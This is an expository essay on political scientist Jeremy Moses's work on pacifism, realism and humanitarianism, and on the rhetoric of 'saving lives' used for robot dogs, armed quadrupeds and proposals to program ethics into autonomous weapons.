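# Jeremy Moses on the rhetoric and politics of autonomous weapons

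## Jeremy Moses's realism and pacifism, and their turn to military technology

Jeremy Moses is an associate professor of political science and international relations at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand. They study the ethics of war and military intervention, and in a contributor's note Moses lists realism, pacifism, humanitarianism and the technology of war as special interests. Their main publications are a book, *Sovereignty and Responsibility* (2014), and articles on pacifism and humanitarian action. More recently, Moses and Geoffrey Ford, a political scientist who works with digital methods, have studied how people describe and justify military robots.

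Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which campaigners call "killer robots", select and attack targets without further human action once activated. One example is a munition that circles until its software recognises an enemy radar and then dives on it. Ordinary armed drones do not qualify, because a pilot chooses the target and fires. Amy Fletcher, a colleague of Moses, summed up the dispute in the University of Canterbury's *Marsden Fund grant supports UC study on 'killer robots' debate* (2020). Supporters expect more precise targeting to kill fewer civilians, and machines to take over risks that soldiers now run. Opponents fear machines that kill without human oversight, in wars so fast and complex that the international rules of conduct cease to matter. Much of the diplomatic argument at United Nations talks in Geneva is about "meaningful human control", the disputed requirement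 that people keep real influence over the use of force.

The case for autonomous weapons is largely the humanitarian claim that they will save lives. Moses had spent most of the previous decade criticising the same claim about wars.

### Sovereignty and the responsibility to protect

That criticism was aimed at the "responsibility to protect", a doctrine that an international commission proposed in 2001, after the genocide in Rwanda, the massacre at Srebrenica and NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo. Under the doctrine, a state's sovereignty carries a duty to protect its people from mass atrocities. If the state fails, the duty passes to other states, which may use force as a last resort. UN members endorsed a more cautious version in 2005.

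Moses's objection starts with the meaning of "sovereignty". *Sovereignty as irresponsibility* (Moses 2012) separates two theories that writers often conflate. In the *de jure* theory, sovereignty is a legal status that can come with conditions. In the *de facto* theory, which Moses draws from Thomas Hobbes, the German jurist Carl Schmitt and the American realist Hans Morgenthau, sovereignty is unlimited power and the capacity to decide. The responsibility to protect belongs to the *de jure* theory, and Moses thinks its supporters have paid too little attention to the *de facto* theory.

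Two of the doctrine's tests for military action show why this matters. The "right authority" test requires approval from a legitimate body, usually taken to be the UN Security Council. But no higher body can make the Council act, or punish its five permanent members for acting badly. The "reasonable prospects" test allows an intervention only if it is likely to succeed. The 2001 commission conceded that this would probably rule out action against any permanent member, even if every other condition were met. The doctrine therefore exposes weak states to intervention far more than strong ones.

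Moses does not, however, admire unlimited power. In a note on Hobbes they describe ruler and subjects as living in "mutual prudence": a ruler who abuses the population badly enough to provoke a revolt is foolish as well as cruel. Two years later, *Sovereignty and Responsibility* (Moses, 2014) applied the distinction to international law and the idea of a world state. It includes a chapter on Libya, where a NATO campaign to protect civilians in 2011 ended with the fall of the government. The book's *Conclusion* (Moses, 2014) accepts that norms have value and influence, but denies that they can guarantee peace or security in a real crisis. It also quotes the political theorist Nicholas Rengger, who warned that widening the state's power to make war, "even for very good reasons", will give the state too much power.

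Moses's position contains a tension, because if norms cannot bind the powerful, a new norm about protecting civilians should do little harm. He resolves it, more openly in later work, by arguing that a norm may fail to restrain force and still help to justify it.

### Where realists and pacifists agree

A pacifist could endorse Rengger's warning, although pacifists are not usually grouped with realists. Realism is the view that power and interest govern international politics, with no authority above states. Pacifism is the principled rejection of war as a means of politics, and it has stronger and weaker forms. Scholars of international relations commonly put the two at opposite ends of a spectrum, with just war theory between them. On this spectrum, realism allows a state to fight when its interests require it, just war theory permits war for a just cause, on proper authority and within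 limits on conduct, and pacifism rules out fighting altogether.

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American theologian who began with anti-war commitments and became a leading realist, criticized the pacifists of the Protestant churches during the Second World War. According to Providence (2020), he held that they unwittingly aided Nazi Germany by trying to stay out of war at any cost. He thought they wrongly supposed that they could live in history without sin or guilt.

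In *Peace without perfection*, which *Cooperation and Conflict* printed in 2018, Moses (2017) accepts the realist premise that human beings are prone to conflict and political violence is always possible. Moses then points out that realists and pacifists both have reason to think it illogical and dangerous to moralise war through just war theory. Pacifists deny that a good cause makes killing right, while realists expect states to present their interests in moral terms and governments convinced of their own righteousness to find compromise harder. Moses proposes combining elements of the two traditions into strategies of non-violence for a world that will stay unstable.

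One can combine realism and pacifism only by separating the prediction that violence will recur from the moral judgement that it is sometimes right. A realist has to accept the prediction but can still be a pacifist by rejecting the judgement. Moses (2021) describes the position in nearly those terms in *A Niebuhrian pacifism for an imperfect world*, as a non-absolute pacifism that accepts that political violence will always be possible but refuses to endorse it morally. Moses draws partly on Niebuhr's attack on liberals who believed in human perfectibility, while acknowledging that Niebuhr himself drifted towards just war thinking.

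Niebuhr might not have welcomed this use of his ideas. *Reinhold Niebuhr and the Christian realist pendulum* (2021), an article in the same journal issue, presents him as moving between pacifism and intervention as he judged each situation to require. On this reading, the freedom to judge each case was central to his approach, and a standing refusal to endorse any war gives it up.

In *Anarchy, pacifism and realism*, Moses (2018) asks what international law would look like if nobody used it to justify force. He draws on an anarchist pacifist argument that a sovereign legal order needs violence to establish and enforce it, so a consistent pacifist ought to be an anarchist. That conclusion is radical within a state, but relations between states are already anarchic in the sense that states have no common ruler. Moses tentatively suggests that this anarchy, which realists usually treat as the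 reason wars happen, might be what allows a non-violent international law to develop, because there is no world sovereign whose orders such a law would have to enforce.

They take support from *Law Without Force*, by the political theorist Gerhart Niemeyer, and from the "weak pacifism" of the Italian legal philosopher Danilo Zolo, who distrusted plans to secure peace through a stronger central power. Moses concedes that no concrete programme of reform could bring about such a law, and offers the idea as a point of reference for imagining other forms of justice. This modest claim leaves open what happens when a state ignores the law. Christoyannopoulos, in *An Anarcho-Pacifist Reading of International Relations*, has since developed a more radical critique of the international order from the same two traditions.

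### A pacifist ethos for aid agencies

Moses's most practical statement of the position concerns organisations such as the Red Cross. Moses, in *Why Humanitarianism Needs a Pacifist Ethos* (2020), begins from the four principles that the Red Cross set out in 1965: humanity, impartiality, neutrality and independence. There are two arguments for neutrality. One is practical: armies are more likely to let aid workers through if they trust them not to take sides. The other is a matter of principle. An agency that serves humanity has to treat friend and enemy alike as human beings, and a state at war cannot. Here Moses borrows from Schmitt, who argued that "humanity" corresponds to no real political grouping, so that a state claiming to fight for it is misusing the word. (Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933, and realists who use the argument are borrowing from an awkward source.)

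On Moses's account, many agencies gave up this restraint in the 1990s. They took up human rights, democracy and the "root causes" of conflict, and some began lobbying governments for military action. Governments in turn adopted the language of relief. Moses sees the same pattern in the laws of war, which states wrote to restrain armies and now also use to discredit their enemies and defend their own killing as lawful.

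The paper's shakiest evidence concerns the White Helmets, a Western-funded rescue group in Syria. Moses repeats allegations that members took part in executions, citing press reports, including one from the website Consortium News, and says in a note that the group's role is "intensely contested". He could have made his argument without the allegations, because the group's association with a campaign for a no-fly zone, which an air force would have had to enforce, is enough to raise the question of neutrality.

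Moses's remedy is to add pacifism to the principles as an "ethos", meaning a disposition that an organisation aims at without expecting to achieve it in full. Individual aid workers need not be pacifists, but the institution should refuse to support war, whoever wages it and however they present it. Moses therefore rejects the "neither pro-war nor anti-war" stance that two Médecins Sans Frontières writers said the organisation took on the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An agency could also use the ethos to judge its own work, and leave a place where its aid was feeding the local war economy.

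This pacifism is political, and Moses takes the idea partly from Kimberly Hutchings, whose *Pacifism is dirty* (2018) defends pacifism as a practice committed to a world without war and militarism. In that version, changing institutions matters more than keeping one's own conscience clean. It is also an answer of sorts to Niebuhr, who portrayed pacifists as wanting to be free of guilt.

### Atrocity and invasion

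It does not answer the harder part of Niebuhr's charge. If an army is massacring civilians or has invaded a neighbour to conquer it, and only force is likely to stop it, a principle that never endorses force seems to abandon the victims.

Moses addresses atrocities directly. Critics have long attacked the Red Cross for its public silence about the Nazi concentration camps and about the alleged genocide in the Biafran war of the late 1960s. Moses writes that a pacifist ethos "does not and cannot provide an answer to this problem" of whether the Red Cross should have spoken out. If anything, Moses thinks, the ethos strengthens the case for silence where denunciation might feed a call for war. Moses also thinks an agency that goes on treating victims is still taking a political stance. Following the journalist David Rieff, Moses answers the charge of naivety by arguing that the real utopians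 are those who expect armies to solve the problem of human suffering.

This is defensible as advice to a relief agency. Moses quotes Philippe Gaillard, who led the Red Cross in Rwanda in 1994 and described the work as bringing "a measure of humanity, always insufficient, into situations that should not exist." But the advice is harder to defend in the case of the camps, even for an agency, because the Red Cross had very little access to them and its silence gained little help for the people inside. The defence also does not extend to a government with troops nearby. Interventions often go wrong, as in Libya, but that does not mean standing aside in Rwanda was right.

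Invasion is a still harder case, and the 2020 paper is not about states that have to defend themselves. The 2021 position seems to imply that an invaded country will probably fight, that this should surprise nobody, and that a pacifist should still decline to call the fighting just. A critic can fairly ask what good that refusal does the people under attack, or whether someone protected by other people's soldiers can honestly take this position. Some pacifists answer with civilian-based defence, in which a population makes an occupation unworkable by refusing to cooperate. This at least gives the invaded population a way to resist, but it is very risky against an army willing to kill on a large scale.

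Moses returned to the dispute in 2024 with "Gaza and the Political and Moral Failure of the Responsibility to Protect", published in the *Journal of Intervention and Statebuilding*. Five years earlier, Moses had proposed saving part of the doctrine by separating prevention from intervention. Moses now wrote that the doctrine "no longer represents a viable normative agenda for humanitarianism" (quoted in Hobson 2024, *A World Without Alternatives*). Moses also wrote that Gaza had called into question international humanitarian law, human rights law and humanitarianism in general.

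Supporters of the doctrine point out that force was always meant to be its last resort, and that since Libya most of them have put prevention first. Richard Illingworth, a contributor to the same debate, asked the critics what their alternative was. Hobson, who shares much of Moses's view, replied that the doctrine had failed and that two decades of effort were no reason to keep it. The point about effort seems right, but Hobson admitted to having no alternative.

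### Humane war

The idea of "humane war" connects these arguments to weapons, because it holds that making war less cruel can make it easier to accept. James Der Derian, a scholar of international relations, wrote in *Virtuous War* about the attraction of fighting from a distance, with few or no casualties on one's own side and a sense of moral duty. Maja Zehfuss argued in *War and the Politics of Ethics* that the Western commitment to fighting ethically has enabled violence more than it has constrained it. The historian Samuel Moyn wrote in *Humane* that after the September 11 attacks, critics of American wars concentrated on torture and unlawful killing, won some real improvements, and left the wars themselves with less opposition. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) opened its notice for a 2022 event on Moyn's book with the claim that "we have entered an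 age of endless war."

The reasoning is partly arithmetic. If a new weapon halves the number of civilians killed in each strike, and governments then order twice as many strikes, the same number of civilians die. If they order three times as many, more die than before. Whether governments behave like this is hard to establish empirically, since nobody can rerun a war with cruder weapons. Cruelty has not reliably ended wars, and a family living near a target has good reason to prefer the more careful strike. Moyn objects that the effort to make war more humane has displaced the effort to stop it, though he does not want crueller wars.

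The argument applies to autonomous weapons even if they work as intended. Most objections to "killer robots" concern errors, such as software that mistakes a farmer for a fighter. The critic of humane war can grant that the software works and still worry that a weapon which spares soldiers and civilians will make the next war easier to start. This critic distrusts the humanitarian framing, which presents a technology or a war mainly as a way to save lives. The argument is also hard to test, because good performance by the weapon does not count against it.

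### The Marsden project

Studying that framing requires knowing who uses it and where. In 2019 the Marsden Fund, New Zealand's main public fund for basic research, awarded $842,000 to a three-year project at Canterbury that began in 2020. According to the University of Canterbury's *Visualizing the Lethal Autonomous Weapons or 'Killer Robots' Debate* (2023), Moses was principal investigator and Fletcher co-principal investigator, with Ford and Sian Troath as postdoctoral fellows.

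The team aimed to map the debate across academic, intergovernmental, corporate and social media sources, which the University of Canterbury said nobody had yet done systematically. They planned to use text-mining software, some of which Ford had written, to find patterns in collections of documents too large to read. Such software can help with discourse analysis, the systematic study of how language presents a subject and what that presentation makes acceptable. A program can show, for example, that a company's announcements often put "robot" near "rescue", but a person still has to read the announcements to work out why.

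The university hoped that the findings would help regulators. Its publicity used some of the rhetoric under study, presenting autonomous weapons as the next revolution in warfare after gunpowder and nuclear weapons. AI researchers had made the same comparison in a 2015 open letter calling for a ban. Moses and Ford later published a study of robot dogs in 2021 and another of attempts to program ethics into weapons in 2023. With Troath, they also wrote about New Zealand's position on a treaty.

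## Robot dogs, drones and the promise to save lives

Moses and Ford published their study of robot dogs, *See Spot save lives*, in *Digital War* in 2021. Spot is a yellow four-legged robot, roughly the size of a German Shepherd, that the American company Boston Dynamics sells mainly for industrial work. It can climb stairs, open doors and carry cameras. A person usually steers it by remote control, so it is not a lethal autonomous weapon, and Moses and Ford knew of no case of anyone using it to kill. But many people talked about it as a killer robot, and the company clearly wanted to change their minds.

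### From BigDog to Spot

Spot descends from BigDog, a robot pack mule meant to haul soldiers' gear over ground too rough for wheels or tracks. DARPA, which funds research for the US military, paid for it. Moses and Ford date the start of the project to 2003. Pusic and Garon (2024), in *Robot Dogs for Surveillance and Policing*, date the first prototype to 2005 and credit NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory with its vision system. DARPA then commissioned a larger version, but had abandoned it by late 2015 because it was too noisy to take on operations. Meanwhile, Boston Dynamics had been building smaller, faster robots, also with DARPA's support, and in February 2015 it produced the first Spot, which was quieter and ran on a battery. US Marines tried it later that year, sending it ahead to scout in a room-clearing exercise.

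Meanwhile, the company's owners were steering it towards civilian customers. Google bought it in 2013 and said it would honour existing military contracts but did not plan to become a military contractor. The Japanese investment firm SoftBank took over in 2017, and the carmaker Hyundai in 2021. Spot went on sale in 2019, and the lease prohibited customers from using it "to physically harm or intimidate people".

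The late 2025 version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* still prohibits using the robot as a weapon "or to enable any weapon". A buyer who breaks that clause loses the warranty, which would do little to deter an army. The same terms require anyone buying Spot for public safety work to prepare a "communications strategy" and review it with the company. Besides advertising the robot itself, Boston Dynamics therefore has some say in how police forces present it.

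### Thirteen years of tweets

To find out how the public had reacted, Moses and Ford collected 117,215 tweets from May 2007 to August 2020. Each mentioned Boston Dynamics together with a general word such as "dog" or "quadruped", or the name of one of its four-legged robots. They excluded retweets so that a few viral posts would not dominate the sample. They then analysed the 88,970 tweets in English, about three-quarters of the total.

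Moses and Ford scored the tweets with VADER, an open-source program for measuring sentiment in social media. VADER looks up a tweet's words in a list that people have rated as positive or negative, adjusts for negation and emphasis, and combines the ratings into a score that counts as positive, neutral or negative. In *Text analysis*, Ford describes extending the program to show which words most affected the scores across the whole collection. Moses and Ford then examined those words by concordancing, which means listing every occurrence of a word with the text on either side of it, so that a reader can see how hundreds of people used "terrifying", for example.

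By VADER's count, people mostly liked the robots. Positive tweets outnumbered negative ones in 103 of 117 months, or 88%. (The collection spans 160 months, but Moses and Ford's chart omits sentiment for months with fewer than 50 tweets, which probably explains the gap.)

This count gives a quiet month the same weight as a busy one, and in the second-busiest month, February 2018, more tweets were negative (35.5%) than positive (28.0%). Boston Dynamics released a video that month of two Spots working together to get through a closed door. In April 2020, when the news was about Spot helping hospitals assess patients without exposing staff to COVID-19, 55.8% of tweets were positive.

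Eight of the ten busiest months coincided with the release of a Boston Dynamics video. The other two followed news stories, one about Google's purchase of the company and one about Spot herding sheep in New Zealand and broadcasting social distancing rules in a Singapore park. The company had considerable control over when people talked about its robots, but less over what they said.

Moses and Ford concluded that VADER had overstated approval, partly because of sarcasm. One user wrote, "Great, @BostonDynamics made a robot dog that can open doors", and added that *Black Mirror* was now closer to a documentary. Boston Dynamics' videos inspired an episode of this dystopian television series, "Metalhead", in which robot dogs hunt people down. VADER scored the tweet as positive because its word list rates "great" as positive and does not include *Black Mirror*. Other users combined praise and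 fear in phrases such as "adorable, yet horrifying", where the positive and negative ratings partly cancelled out.

This establishes the direction of the error but not its size. *Black Mirror* came up 1,041 times, or about once in every 85 tweets, and the *Terminator* films 400 times. Moses and Ford do not estimate how many tweets VADER scored wrongly, though they could have done so by labelling a random sample by hand.

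The pessimism may also be overstated. Of the 300 uses of "doomed", 154 came from people sharing one article on the technology site Engadget, which opened with a joke that "we're doomed". Excluding retweets did not remove this kind of repetition.

In May 2021 Moses and Ford wrote a shorter account for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. They said responses had been "significantly less positive than Boston Dynamics would like" and illustrated this with a word cloud of negative terms, but did not mention the 103 months. "Ambivalence", the word they use in *Digital War*, fits the evidence better.

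### A phrase with two uses

Marc Raibert, who founded Boston Dynamics and ran it until 2019, understood the value of the videos. In 2013 he praised YouTube because "you show what you want to show". In 2019 he said it "really bothered" him that journalists called the robots terrifying. He blamed science fiction, and pointed out that robots have none of the emotions or ego that lead people to act maliciously. His successor, Robert Playter, also dismissed the fears as "fiction".

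This reply does not address the more serious worry, which is about the people who will own the robots. A New York art collective made this point in early 2021 by mounting a paintball gun on a Spot and letting internet users drive it around a gallery. Boston Dynamics condemned any portrayal of its technology that "promotes violence, harm, or intimidation". Police use raises the same worry even when the robots are unarmed. By late 2025 around 60 US police departments were using Spot, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Robot dogs have role in thoughtful policing, Co-Director says* (2025). The co-director, Ryan Calo, thinks the robots can have a place in policing, but he said that people's unease was "not just a psychological quirk".

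Boston Dynamics' later publicity showed Spot dancing, fetching a drink and inspecting places too dangerous for people. The company found a stronger theme in the pandemic, and in 2020 it promoted Spot as a way to "save lives, and fight COVID-19". That October, Raibert told an industry conference that COVID had "opened up a lot of people's minds" to robots.

Military researchers had been making the same promise for two decades. John Blitch, a former US Army Special Forces commander, managed DARPA's programme on small mobile robots from 1998 to 2001. In a 1999 paper, he and Krotkov argued that robots would save lives in urban warfare by doing the tasks that get soldiers killed, giving soldiers information that made their missions less risky, and making forces more effective, so that they suffered fewer casualties. Blitch later turned to "rescue robots" for finding people in collapsed buildings.

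The third way of saving lives stretches the phrase considerably, because by that reasoning a better machine gun saves lives too. Krotkov and Blitch were mainly counting lives on their own side, whereas a rescue robot saves whoever is under the rubble. People can use "save lives" for both cases without saying whose lives they mean.

Moses and Ford mainly argue that this overlap helps the military. Spot and its competitors are platforms, so the buyer decides what they carry and what software they run. A robot that carries a radiation sensor into a damaged reactor could also carry a rifle into a house. If people come to know the machine as a rescuer, they may be less alarmed when an army buys it and less inclined to support a ban. Moses and Ford accept that robot dogs have real humanitarian uses. Their objection, which extends the critique of humane war to a product, is that companies emphasize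 those uses to manage how people feel about the others.

The phrase has remained popular with armed forces. Kirtland Air Force Base's *Robot dogs protect lives through innovation* (2023) quotes the view that the robots could "save Airmen's lives". Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, tried Spot in field training, and the academy's Modern War Institute credited the robot with the "capability to save lives in real-world scenarios". Chinese state media use a similar phrase. CGTN's *China's 'robotic wolves' rehearse ahead of Airshow China* (2026) describes four-legged combat robots that "enter high-risk areas in place of humans".

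### Drones as the precedent

In their argument about robot dogs, Moses and Ford use drones as an example of a technology that has already been through the same process. They rely on Kristin Bergtora Sandvik and Kjersti Lohne, who examined the idea of the "humanitarian drone" in 2014 and found a "strong commercial logic" behind it. Manufacturers wanted to sell more drones to governments, and relief work gave them new uses to offer. The manufacturers also felt under attack from activists and critical journalists, and a humanitarian image gave them legitimacy with the public.

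Moses and Ford apply both motives to Spot. The first is easy to accept, since a company that wants to sell robots for dangerous workplaces will naturally talk about safety. The second needs more support, because it means that the humanitarian image also makes the military version more acceptable, whether or not the seller intends it. Moses and Ford claim only that this is "at least arguable".

Drones also differ from Spot in that many people first heard of them as weapons, and the humanitarian uses came later as a kind of rehabilitation. Spot had military funding but had never been a weapon. The drone comparison better fits a company that was willing to arm its robots.

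### Ghost Robotics and the rifle

That company was Ghost Robotics, which grew out of research at the University of Pennsylvania and sells the Vision 60 robot. Its chief executive at the time, Jiren Parikh, said in 2020 that customers could use it for anything from guarding a perimeter to "actually destroying a target". Parikh also said in Digital Trends' *Meet Ghost Robotics, the Boston Dynamics of combat bots* that the company tried not to call its products robot dogs and preferred "Quadrupedal Unmanned Ground Vehicles".

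In October 2021 Ghost Robotics showed a Vision 60 with a remote-controlled sniper rifle on its back at an army trade conference in Washington. According to its product card, the rifle could fire precisely out to 1,200 metres, the defence news site The War Zone reported. The response on Twitter was strongly negative. The president of SWORD, which made the rifle, later assured Fortune that it was for military clients only and "many, many years" from reaching the police, if it ever did.

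Parikh defended the robot with the kind of rhetoric that Moses and Ford study. He played down its autonomy, said that he supported regulation of autonomous weapons, and blamed popular culture for the public's fears. He said it was something to be proud of if the robot had saved even one life. He also predicted that people would get used to such robots "just like armed drones", and that "they just have to be socialized". This was an executive openly describing the process that Moses and Ford suspected, with drones as the model.

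### Whether the promise works

Parikh's remark is good evidence of what one executive hoped for, but not of whether the hope was realistic. Moses and Ford documented what the companies said and how Twitter users felt, but they did not show that the companies' statements changed users' feelings.

The April 2020 figure looks like the best evidence that it did. But "help" is a positive word in VADER's list, so a tweet that copied a headline about robots helping doctors would tend to score as positive whatever its author thought of robots. Even if the warmth was real, it was towards a hospital robot. Testing the argument would require showing some people a rescue video and others a neutral one, then asking both groups about an armed version of the same machine.

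There is some evidence against a strong version of the claim. By 2021 the public had seen years of dancing robots and a year of pandemic robots, and people still reacted badly to the rifle. That same year, a public backlash ended the New York police department's contract for Spot early. As late as October 2026, Pearl (2026), in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now*, still introduced Boston Dynamics to readers as the maker of "unsettling robot videos that go viral". The messaging has not made people forget the killer robots, though it is hard to rule out that it has made them less hostile than they would otherwise have been.

 

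### The pledge and the armies

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers, including Unitree of China, published an open letter, reproduced in full in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). They promised not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or help others to do so, and to review customers' plans "when possible". One reason they gave was that armed robots would damage public trust in the technology. They also said they did not object to the existing technologies that states use to defend themselves. Stop Killer Robots' *Robotics industry takes a stand* publicised the letter.

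The pledge supports Moses and Ford on one point, since the companies were treating public feeling as a commercial asset. But it counts against the view that the humanitarian image is only a cover for arms sales, because Boston Dynamics was giving up a possible market. The restriction also had a practical effect at West Point, where it kept weapons off Spot during the cadets' trial.

Ghost Robotics did not sign the letter. In *Robots in the Real World*, the company applauds the letter's spirit but objects that nobody defined "general purpose". It argues that elected governments should set the rules for weapons, and points to the Pentagon's existing directive on autonomy. It also defends its robots on the grounds that they can "transfer risk from humans to robots", for example by scouting evacuation routes after the 2024 Noto earthquake in Japan. The point about elected governments is fair,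 although it comes from a firm whose main customers are governments and their armed forces.

A manufacturer's promise can do little to control how its robots are used, as Unitree's case soon showed. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed Unitree robots in a joint exercise with Cambodia, where a soldier said they could replace humans "in reconnaissance and target strikes". Kharon, a research firm that investigated the company in 2025, also described a Chinese military video from that April in which a Unitree robot fires an automatic rifle. Unitree says that it does not sell to the military, and Kharon could not establish how the army got the robots. American forces did not respect the pledge either. In the autumn of 2023 US Marines fixed a rocket launcher to a Unitree robot, and Martina (2026), in *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs*, reported that Unitree had based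 its most successful models on research that the US military paid for.

In September 2024, the US Army sent a Vision 60 with a rifle on an "artificial intelligence-enabled" turret to Saudi Arabia to test it against drones, according to *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024). According to *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, Chinese troops rehearsed an assault in October 2025 behind "robot wolves" carrying rifles and rocket launchers. In a 5 December 2026 report on the Beijing news site Qianlong, an expert from the wolves' state-owned manufacturer said they could also carry a light missile and now operated as a pack.

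These were all exercises, trials or displays. In December 2025 Gavin Kenneally, by then chief executive of Ghost Robotics, told the defence publisher Janes that the US military still had no formal requirement for four-legged robots. Martina wrote in August 2026 that armies had not yet deployed walking robots widely in battle, and that most of the roughly 1,000 Vision 60s shipped had gone to military and government customers for surveillance and search.

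The Chinese military video does not fit Moses and Ford's account very well. Its title, "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", was clearly not meant to soothe the public. Armies sometimes want their weapons to frighten people, especially the enemy. The promise to save lives is more useful to a company or government trying to win over a doubtful public at home.

Ukraine has used both messages at once. Its forces already fight with armed ground robots that people control remotely. Noone (2026), in *These terrifying robots could be the future of war*, describes an attack in which two of these robots and three aerial drones killed five Russian soldiers. When the Ukrainian military announced a competition for new designs, it said it wanted to "reduce risks to military personnel", and illustrated the announcement with *Terminator*-like robots shooting at human-shaped targets.

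## Programming ethics into weapons

A robot maker's promise not to arm its machines does not bind its customers. Some engineers have therefore proposed equipping weapons with software that would stop them from firing unlawfully. Moses and Ford discussed this idea in *Encoding the Enemy* (2023), an article in *Global Society* on the politics of "ethical algorithmic war". The work they cite includes a plan to make robots obey the laws of war, a DARPA programme on common sense, and a language model that generates moral judgments.

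### Arkin's ethical governor

The plan comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, who set it out in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Its central part is an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. Programmers supply it with international law and the rules of engagement for each operation.

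Programming ethics into weapons relies mainly on two legal principles, distinction and proportionality. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) explains distinction as separating combatants from non-combatants, and proportionality as keeping expected collateral damage in proportion to the military objective. In Arkin's design, the robot may fire only if no rule forbids the attack and its orders require it. Another routine then searches for the weapon and firing position that would succeed with the least collateral damage. If even that option would do too much damage, the robot does not fire.

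Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulation based on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan. An American drone had filmed a large group of suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral, and US forces did not attack because the group was in a cemetery. In the simulation, the governor also withheld permission to fire.

In a simulation, the programmers can label a location as a cemetery for the governor. A real robot would have to identify the cemetery from its sensor data, and *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats this as the crucial difficulty. Even a governor with perfect rules will allow the massacre of a wedding party if the software feeding it has labelled the guests as a column of fighters.

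### Common sense and moral verdicts

Labelling a scene correctly often takes knowledge that nobody thinks to write down. David Gunning's 2018 concept paper for DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme proposed two ways for computers to gain this knowledge. They could learn from experience as an infant does, beginning with how objects move and what other people are trying to do, or they could read the web and build a store of everyday facts. The programme was general research, but a weapon would need the same abilities to tell a man burying a bomb from a man mending a road. Language models have since acquired much of the everyday knowledge that Gunning found missing.

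In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a language model that went beyond facts to make moral judgements. They had trained it on about 1.7 million judgements that people had made of everyday situations. A user typed in an action and Delphi gave a verdict. For example, it rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as acceptable, and killing one to please your child as wrong. The researchers did not intend it for weapons and warned people not to take its advice.

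Zeerak Talat and colleagues replied within weeks in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objecting that Delphi averages the opinions of the crowd workers who supplied its data and presents the result as a judgement about what is right. A more accurate model would not fix this, because "accurate" here means agreeing with those workers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that the data mostly reflected American views. This matters much more for a weapon than for questions about household manners, because the people the weapon is aimed at probably did not contribute to the data.

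### A girl with goats

*Tools of war and virtue* discusses a story from *Army of None*, by the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre. In 2004 Scharre's sniper team was watching Taliban infiltration routes on the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan when villagers spotted them. A girl of "maybe five or six" came up the trail with a couple of goats. She was scouting for Taliban fighters, which in Scharre's view made her a lawful target. Nobody on the team considered shooting her, or raised the possibility when they reviewed the failed mission afterwards.

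If a robot with Arkin's governor had been there instead, and its rules matched the law as Scharre reads it, the robot could have killed her without breaking any of them. Arkin's reply is that rules of engagement can be stricter than the law, so a programmer could forbid attacks on children. That would probably work here, but somebody would have to think of the case beforehand, whereas Scharre's team needed no instruction. The ban would also give the Taliban a reason to use more child scouts, though the soldiers' own restraint did too.

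The questions so far, whether the robot follows its rules and whether those rules are good, don't explain why someone scouting for the Taliban was a target. The US government decided that after the September 11 attacks. In the 1980s the CIA funded Jalaluddin Haqqani, an Afghan commander who was fighting Soviet troops in the same border region. After 2001 Haqqani sided with the Taliban, and American forces tried to kill him. No sensor could have detected from his appearance that he had become an enemy, so somebody would have had to enter that into the system.

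### Schmitt's friend and enemy

Carl Schmitt, the jurist from whom Moses had already borrowed, built a theory of politics around that decision. In *The Concept of the Political*, Schmitt argued that the basic political distinction is between friend and enemy, as the basic moral one is between good and evil. For Schmitt, the enemy is a public enemy, a group that one's own group may have to fight and kill, even if its members are neither wicked nor disliked. He also held that only the groups in the conflict can decide who the enemy is, and that no general rule or neutral third party can decide it for them.

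If Schmitt is right, a governor cannot make this decision, because a governor is a set of general rules. It can only apply a decision that a government has already made.

Moses and Ford cite the book together with a 1929 lecture, "The Age of Neutralizations and Depoliticizations". In it, Schmitt said that Europeans had spent centuries looking for neutral ground on which their quarrels would stop, and had finally settled on technology. He thought this was a mistake, since any side can use a technology. The same is true of Arkin's governor. Two hostile armies could install identical copies, designate each other's soldiers as the enemy, and fight a war in which every weapon on both sides behaved "ethically".

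Schmitt's theory is a poor description of ordinary politics, which is mostly about things like taxes and schools. It also makes naming an enemy sound like more of a choice than it often is. Ukraine had less choice about treating Russia as an enemy in 2022 than Washington had when it changed its mind about Haqqani. But the theory fits well when applied to the narrower question of what assumptions are built into a weapon's software.

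The law also leaves the decision open. Kendall opens *Law's Ends* by quoting the claim that international law has always given two different answers about when and how one may wage war, "depending on who the enemy is". Proportionality leaves room for a similar choice. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, describes how armed forces turn the question of permissible civilian harm into a calculation of "collateral damage". Somebody has to set the limit in that calculation, and a governor would enforce a high limit as reliably as a low one. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for strikes that they expected to kill more than thirty civilians.

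Software already plays a part in designating enemies. A 2018 post on CASTAC's anthropology blog argued that in the American drone campaign, algorithms for identifying terrorists had "radically shifted the idea of who qualifies as a combatant". If a program marks a man as a fighter because of his phone records and movements, it partly determines who the enemy is, though it appears only to find him. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) similarly describes armies as increasingly fighting a "one-dimensional, digital representation of the enemy".

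### The case for machines without anger

None of this shows that Arkin's main claim is wrong. He compares robots with real soldiers, who often behave badly. He cites a 2006 US Army medical survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

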